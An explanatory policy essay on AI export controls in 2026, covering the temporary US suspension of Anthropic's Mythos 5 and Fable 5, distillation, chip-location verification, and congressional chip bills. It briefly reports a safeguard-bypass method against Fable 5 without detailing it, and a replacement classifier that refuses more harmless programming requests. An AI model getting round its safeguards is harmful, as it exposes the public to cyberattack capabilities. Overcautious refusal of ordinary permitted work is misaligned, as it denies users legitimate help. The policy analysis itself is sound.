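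Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

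Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

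He lifted both controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

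Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for bringing them back and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that an order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

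### The reasons for the order

Lutnick justified the restrictions in the letter of 12 June by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

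None of them mentioned market share, and the order makes little sense as trade policy because it hurt an American exporter and treated a Canadian customer the same as a Chinese one. Commercial worries were more likely a reason to end the ban, since a long one could have reduced confidence in the American AI industry.

A weaker explanation is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report of this fear has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

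Others suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But at the government's request, OpenAI also released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, so officials weren't worried about Anthropic alone.

Anthropic argued that the danger was small. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including weaker models of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government can't switch off. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from this bypass. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only one method. It expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Fable 5 without its safeguards would be close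 to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at breaking into software than all but the most skilled people.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. The first restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, in which case Anthropic's evidence counts heavily. The second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available, which makes that evidence irrelevant. The second test is easier to administer and guards against waiting too long, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but it would cover nearly every leading model. Lutnick never published which test he was using, so other developers couldn't tell whether their models would be restricted next.

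### Is using a model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal basis plausible but says it depends on what the government is controlling. Weights are the best fit because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control, so a rule on weights would have affected the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

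The government could also try to control certain answers from AI models. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for using hacking software might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreigner's access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

Treating any use of the model as an export is the hardest position to defend. BIS has said since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to change that. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power Lutnick assumed it had. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries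 to restrict users in every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had tested all models against the same standard. Lutnick withdrew the order before a court could rule on it. The November rule on rented computing didn't rely on his theory, perhaps because government lawyers doubt it, but a secretary could still issue another order by letter.

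### Anthropic, the allies and the sellers

Anthropic has campaigned for export controls more than any other AI company, so the order tested whether it would accept one on its own product. It complied but objected to the evidence and the procedure. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Its position is consistent, but it also suits the company, which would lose fewer customers if the law bound its competitors too. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set the standards.

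Allied governments took a different lesson from the shutdown. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. They compare the shutdown with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service afterwards, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. But most countries cannot train a leading model, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they run open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, on their own computers as a fallback.

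People who want to sell American AI abroad thought the restrictions would help Chinese competitors. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) proposes denying rivals the strongest abilities and restricting military uses, but selling to everyone else. Jamison argues that AI companies improve their models with feedback from users, so turning customers away strengthens the competitors who serve them instead. He wants the world addicted to American technology. Lutnick gave the same goal for selling chips to China, a year before he cut off customers in friendly countries.

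*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) offers evidence that customers were leaving. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that no border could cut users off from it. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open models' share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

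That is better evidence of a long trend than of the ban's effect. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, and most of the rise on OpenRouter probably came before June. The share also measures text processed, which favors cheap models. Still, a bank or ministry choosing a supplier now has a concrete reason to ask what would happen if Washington sent another letter.

### Distillation and open weights

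A lab that wants to distil a stronger model needs nothing from it but ordinary answers, which every paying customer gets. Suppose a lab wants a million worked solutions, each 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words by which developers bill), and pays $25 per million tokens:

1,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $25 = $125,000

If a lab collects about a million answers from a model in a month through 1,000 accounts, each account gets about 33 a day, which looks like a busy programmer's use. The lab can afford this, and the developer has to work out that the accounts belong together. Identity checks and account limits address this better than a licence requirement, because a lab that lies about who it is won't apply for a licence.

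In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, Beijing denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument makes the denial hard to believe, although it doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled American models.

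Someone who expects transformative AI has reason to limit who can query the best models, since rivals can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs. The same person may want hospitals and power companies in dozens of countries to use those models to fix their software before attackers get similar ones. In the economic case, American AI companies want customers everywhere, but any customer might be copying their models. Trade hawks regard distillation as another form of the technology theft that Robert Lighthizer complained about. NVIDIA has less reason to worry about distillation, because copied models also need chips to run.

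The same people disagree about open weights. Publishing a strong model's weights gives its abilities to everyone, including those who will remove its safeguards. But keeping all strong models private concentrates power in a few companies and the government that supervises them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials could use restrictions on access as political leverage over the industry. Outside safety researchers also learn more from examining a model's weights than from reading its answers.

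For those who want to sell American AI abroad, free American models can help win foreign developers, but they also compete with the models OpenAI and Anthropic charge for. A hawk might compare free Chinese models to cheap Chinese solar panels, although American companies can build on the models at no cost. American rules cannot stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing their models, so a US ban on open weights would leave them without American competition in open models.

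### Beijing considers its own limits

China may also restrict access to its own models. A week after Washington lifted its controls, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of the technology, and concern about Mythos had made the talks more urgent. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered open and closed models, including some that were unreleased.

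Later that month the Financial Times described a narrower plan, summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Under the plan, foreigners could still use the best Chinese models online but could no longer download their weights. This is close to the American weights control of 2025. A major difference is that the American control exempted open weights, which the Chinese plan would restrict.

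Online access would preserve revenue and give Beijing the same ability to cut off customers that Washington used in June. But it would remove the main advantage Chinese models offer to a foreign government that fears being cut off. Jamison calls the plan a misstep that American companies should exploit. People worried about dangerous AI could welcome the plan because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests and block the people who make them.

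Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Chinese models still led the open-weight rankings in December, so Beijing had evidently not stopped its labs from publishing strong models. If it later does stop them, countries that have already downloaded Chinese weights will keep them. Singapore, which built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, could keep using the version it has but might not get the next one.

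## Disagreement among people who expect transformative AI

People who expect transformative AI can disagree about Beijing's plan to stop publishing the weights of its best models. Some may welcome it, while others may see it as another step in a race. They also disagree about chip export controls. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want controls to protect a democratic lead, though nothing obliges the leader to use that lead for safety. Others want controls for different reasons, and some want fewer controls.

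### Keeping dangerous AI out of many hands

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should track advanced chips much as arms inspectors track enriched uranium, and keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states, which threats of retaliation may not deter. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

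*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence between the great powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country starts an AI project that could let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. Every government knows this, so none should be willing to start one. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

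Chip controls help here by keeping the number of dangerous projects small enough for governments to monitor. But this argument doesn't justify depriving China of chips, because deterrence works best when neither side fears that the other is about to become impossible to deter. If China is falling further behind, it has a reason to sabotage American projects early, while it still can.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. Hacking may not stop a large project, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They think a government might still take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Governments would struggle to judge when to act, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. The case for keeping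 chips from terrorists is therefore stronger than the case for stable deterrence, and it doesn't depend on deterrence working.

### Counting chips to prepare a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants the world to stop building towards it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on monitoring chips because inspectors can find and count them. Member countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how they are used. Under the treaty, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. BIS's November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre supply Chinese customers with about 47 times that much computing power before it needs a licence.

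The draft's tools include export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions, and visa bans. On this view, today's controls are useful practice, because a government that learns to trace chips to enforce a trade rule learns part of how to enforce a treaty.

The limit of 16 chips shows both the strength and the weakness of the approach. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 control on weights, takes about 70 million chip-hours. On 16 chips that is:

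70,000,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 4.4 million hours, or about 500 years

Better algorithms shorten the training run. A model of the same quality could be trained in one year after about 12 years of progress if algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year, or after four and a half years if they cut it fourfold a year. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some AI research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect that research. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would defeat any scheme based on chips alone.

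Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual route through four institutions:

- National rules would require risk assessments before the largest training runs.
- An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar exports of advanced chips to countries that the agency hadn't certified.
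- The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together.

Access to chips is the reward for taking part, so China could get American chips again by accepting inspections, an option today's controls don't offer. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks chips are easier to police than nuclear technology. Each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so stockpiling wouldn't protect a country from a cut-off for long.

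But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. It could make AI safer in its member countries, but it couldn't halt AI development. For China, it would amount to the present export controls plus an inspectorate.

Time is the other difficulty. Belfield says these institutions may take years or decades to build, and the nuclear agency agreed its model inspection terms 13 years after its founding. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If Lifland and colleagues are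 right, AI may have surpassed top experts long before then.

MIRI's draft avoids the wait by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. The United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres, and it is very unclear whether either would.

### Controls as a cause of the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also at Cambridge, thinks the race that controls are supposed to win is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a judgement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. One of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using the technology across the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute,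 which a state project to build such systems would need.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could come true. If American officials keep saying that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, Chinese officials may start to believe it. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

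That is evidence about what American officials say, and only indirectly about chips. The Trump administration has talked of a race while loosening chip controls. Some of the evidence even favours controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is right, a shortage of chips may be one reason China isn't racing.

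A more direct objection to the controls is that they may raise the risk of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. When China could buy the chips freely, a war that destroyed the factories would have cut off both countries. Now it would hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a spiral in which tighter controls lead a cornered China to seek leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This is plausible, but hard to weigh against Beijing's other reasons for wanting or avoiding a war. China also buys many other chips from Taiwan. Belfield et al. estimated that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so a war would still badly hurt Chinese phone and computer makers.

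Some people who think superintelligence may be close want Washington to ease the controls for that reason. They think the world needs a joint pause, which requires trust, and that an embargo damages trust. They also doubt that China would sign a deal that left it permanently behind, so the United States would have to let China catch up first or give up some of its own capability, and a larger lead would mean giving up more. Washington and Moscow signed their main nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet arsenal had more or less caught up. One proponent of easing the controls grants that the case for keeping them is stronger if superintelligence is a century away. By contrast, the Brookings commentary favoured looser controls if superintelligence was not imminent.

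Washington's decision to license H200s was an overture of sorts to China, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. But this is a poor test of the argument, because the Trump administration presented the sales as good for American industry, not as a step towards a pause. Controls haven't ruled out diplomacy either. Transformer notes that the two governments were considering official talks on AI in 2026, with most controls still in force. Lifting every restriction in advance would leave Washington with less to offer in the negotiations.

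In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that a race mentality makes governments refuse binding limits because they fear the limits will hold them back more than their rivals. American officials reject a global pause and back chip controls and voluntary agreements among allies. Abiri also thinks a lead in AI doesn't last. On a popular ranking in which users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much compute.

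But users may not notice the difference between two strong models, and tests with private questions still put the best open models many months behind. Abiri argues mainly against deregulation, and a government could accept that argument, regulate its own AI companies strictly and still restrict chips.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. This is the best answer to the claim that controls inevitably contribute to a race, but it depends on Beijing being able to distinguish the two policies.

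### How soon a chip policy takes effect

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in an online debate in 2025 that chip policy makes little difference no matter when advanced AI arrives. If AI takes off within a few years, in his view, companies have already built or planned the factories and power plants that will matter. If it improves gradually, models will spread everywhere long before faster growth gives any country a decisive edge, and the gains will go to whoever makes the most use of AI. Manheim compared chips to oil, which he thinks did more for the countries that built industries on it than for those that pumped it.

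He added that a ban usually works like a tax, raising the price of chips in China without keeping them out. Less efficient chips would still be worth running where electricity was cheap enough.

One critic replied that a tax can have a large effect. Sanctions didn't stop Russia from exporting oil, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. The critic also objected that Manheim had left out the middle of the range of arrival dates, since controls could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrived between 2025 and 2035.

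Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, answered by separating the controls according to how quickly they work:

- **Chips.** A lab needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install them and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A new restriction therefore shows up in models after one to two and a half years. It limits how many users the lab can serve even sooner.
- **Chipmaking machines.** China lost access to extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2019, and the effect on its chips was clear by about 2023. Grunewald expected new restrictions made in 2025 to affect Chinese AI models around 2030.
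- **Memory and chip design software.** These probably fall somewhere in between.

Grunewald also argued that it matters who owns the chips, because large developers prefer to own their chips or have exclusive use of them, and a lab that rents can lose its access when Washington changes the rules. Manheim accepted that chips are much less interchangeable than he had assumed, and that export controls on them probably matter. He still thought that policies on where to build chip factories would come too late if AI took off soon.

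By Grunewald's figures, a chip restriction imposed in December 2026 would affect Chinese models between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029, while a restriction on chipmaking machines would affect them around 2031 or 2032. People who expect AI to surpass the best experts before 2028 should therefore care mostly about restrictions already in place and about chips that run finished models. New rules on machines matter most to people who expect that to happen in the 2030s.

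### How a chip can show where it is

Any restriction on chips weakens if buyers can move them after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reviewed ways to check on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and keeps a record that lets others recognise its signature.
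2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.
5. The server converts that time into a maximum distance, since no signal travels faster than light.
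6. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, its distance is at most:

200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 km

The chip could be in a Malaysian data centre just across the border, but it can't be in China, because a reply from Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away in China's far south, would take at least 20 milliseconds. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but over 8,000 kilometres the delay would be about 80 milliseconds, which is much easier to detect.

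The timing method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a reply in 2 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 200 kilometres, wouldn't show which country the chip was in. The time the chip takes to sign the number makes its possible distance even less certain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends combining timing with other evidence near borders.

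A fast reply shows that a chip is close, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay to hide the chip's position. Regulators would therefore have to treat chips that answer slowly, or not at all, as suspect until the owner explains. A cheat can also exploit a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds. If the server assumes that signals travel at half the speed of light in fibre, a chip in Hainan with a direct private line would seem to be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. Assuming that signals travel at the physical limit avoids that mistake but requires more servers. Someone who took over a server or extracted a chip's key could fake the result entirely.

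Checking the location of exported chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require these checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but on a timeline of two to four years and with fairly low precision.

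Timing works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't track them during shipping or storage and would have missed the H200s reportedly piled up in Hong Kong. But it would make it harder to fool inspectors with dummy servers bearing copied serial numbers, as the defendants did according to the indictment in the Supermicro case, because a dummy has no key and can't respond to the check. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as the first check, followed by video or physical inspections when something looked wrong. They also suggest picking chips at random and requiring the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy within a day or two.

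Finding out who is using a chip, and for what, requires customer records and audits of cloud companies. Location checks and counts of server racks don't show this.

People who want to protect a lead, keep AI out of dangerous hands or prepare a halt can all support location checks. The checks would have to cover different chips in each case:

| Purpose | Chips that must answer | Who must trust the result |
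|---|---|---|
| Protect a democratic lead | American chips sold abroad | Washington |
| Keep AI from terrorists and rogue states | Advanced chips in any country | The governments that host them |
| Halt AI development | All advanced chips, including those in the United States and those made by Huawei | Washington and Beijing |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for future AI agreements. Such a trial would test the technology, but not whether rivals trust each other's measurements. A network of servers run by NVIDIA and supervised by BIS could satisfy the US government, but the Chinese government would have no reason to accept the network's findings.

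The checks could also make a treaty harder to reach if they gave Washington power over the chips. Under some proposals, a chip would shut down when it couldn't confirm that it was in a permitted country, and Ansari expects many governments to reject a shutdown switch controlled by one country. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking functions in advanced chips.

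## Alliances in Congress and how long controls last

Congress is now close to passing a law that would require location checks on exported chips and ban the sale of Blackwell chips to China. The lawmakers and campaigners who advanced the bills disagree about why AI matters, and they lost their first big fight in 2025.

### Who wants the controls

On 17 June 2026, 22 people signed a letter asking the leaders of both chambers to put five export control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. The letter, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), came from FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. Most of the signers work on defence or China, many of them at conservative think tanks such as the Hudson Institute. The signers also include Jon Toomey,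 who leads the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for tariffs on behalf of manufacturers. Two others, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, lead groups that campaign about the dangers of AI.

The letter's reasons are mostly military, such as the Chinese armed forces' interest in AI for drone warfare. The signers add an economic worry, that Chinese memory chips could displace American and allied ones. They don't mention superintelligence or losing control of AI, so Gastfriend and Steinhauser signed a case for controls that omits the dangers their own groups talk about. That makes sense if the controls would have the same effect whatever the stated reason, but officials who later revise the rules will find no safety purpose on record to protect.

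Another drawback of the alliance is that safety groups may later have to answer the race argument they helped to spread, because opponents of AI safety laws use it too. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China, and its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would help China surge ahead.

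AI companies divide over export controls partly according to what they buy and sell. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, both supported a 2025 bill that would have given American buyers priority, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *White House Urges Congress to Reject GAIN AI Export Curbs*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents both companies, opposed the bill, as did NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

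### The bill that Congress dropped in 2025

After the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, industry, labour groups and China hawks all tried to shape what came next, as Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025) reports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which covered about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. Companies seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to those countries would have had to certify that they had first offered the chips to American buyers through a public notice, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*.

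Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) defended the bill by arguing that Chinese orders compete with American ones for scarce capacity. If NVIDIA had spare capacity, the group added, it could meet American demand and then export as before. This is a good reply to NVIDIA, which opposed the bill while saying that American customers faced no shortage. If there was no shortage, the certificate would have burdened NVIDIA little, apart from delay and the legal risk of signing it.

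In September 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that it had "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act. In a letter published by ITI (2025), the council that represents Microsoft and Amazon called the bill "overly broad" and said it would strain BIS's limited staff and budget. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill also covered older chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier rules. David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the bill. The administration feared that it would clash with its recent deals to sell chips to China, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

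Some critics also said that the bill would leave allies short of chips. Fedasiuk (2025) replied in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* that they had misread the bill, which restricted sales only to China and other countries on a short list. He seems to be right, because Brookings, which opposed the bill, describes a similar list.

The Senate passed GAIN AI in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but the House version had no equivalent. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* reports that a group of national security experts asked Congress that autumn to keep it, just after President Trump had discussed chip sales with Xi Jinping. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were lobbying against it. Negotiators then left it out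 of the final bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* describes this as a lobbying win for NVIDIA, though Beijing's import bans greatly reduced its value.

GAIN AI failed over chips, since Congress was willing to act against China in other ways that year. The final bill limited American investment in China, one of several measures that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had pushed for (Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025)).

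Its main idea survived anyway. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, credits the bill for the part of the January 2026 rule on H200 sales that protects American buyers. The hawks won priority for American buyers, but the same rule also opened the Chinese market to the chips.

### The four bills of 2026

Reuters reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills in November 2026. Each bill offers something different to each part of the coalition.

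| Bill | What it would do | For people worried about dangerous AI | For trade hawks | For military hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months and let Congress review other licences | A longer lead | American buyers come first | Fewer chips for China's forces |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where advanced chips are | A start on knowing where compute is | Less smuggling to Chinese competitors | Less smuggling to military buyers |
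| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines | Less Chinese-made compute in the 2030s | Less competition from Chinese chipmakers | Longer Chinese dependence on foreign chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control rented computing | Customer checks by cloud companies | Less help for Chinese AI companies | No American compute for military research |

Banks also sponsors GAIN AI's successor, the AI Overwatch Act. Before approving a licence for a chip weaker than Blackwell, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply, take up foundry capacity, break limits on military use or let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. The certification would cover both American buyers' access to chips and national security.

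The June letter proposed treating chip exports like arms sales, which Congress can review before they go ahead. The current version of the bill gives Congress 30 days to block a licence. If the review works as it does for arms sales, blocking a licence will take a resolution that the president can veto, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. The review would still make licences public sooner than the H200 approvals, whose records Mast published about six months after the last one.

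Some supporters of the Chip Security Act have a commercial interest in it. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it in June, while chip industry lobbyists said it would hold back the industry's business (Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). NVIDIA has since moved towards the bill's aim. It announced on 30 November that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse the software.

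The MATCH Act would burden allies the most. The June letter's signers blame allies' looser rules for China's access to deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the older type that China uses to make its better chips. The bill gives allied governments 150 days to align their controls with America's.

### The 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 in April, according to the conservative economic group American Compass. In June the armed services committees approved the defence bills themselves, by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk.

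In July senior senators put the three chip bills into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill, after shortening the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. But Democrats voted against starting debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

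The White House and the technology industry still opposed the three chip bills in late August, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). Supporters therefore had reason to expect a repeat of 2025.

Then Huang resigned in November, after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Reuters reports that American authorities suspect the former executive of spying for China and suspect the company of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

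With Huang gone, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was a "developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China. White House officials were discussing whether to push out Lutnick, two people told Reuters. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans joining Democrats in calls for tighter rules. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, urged Congress to use the moment.

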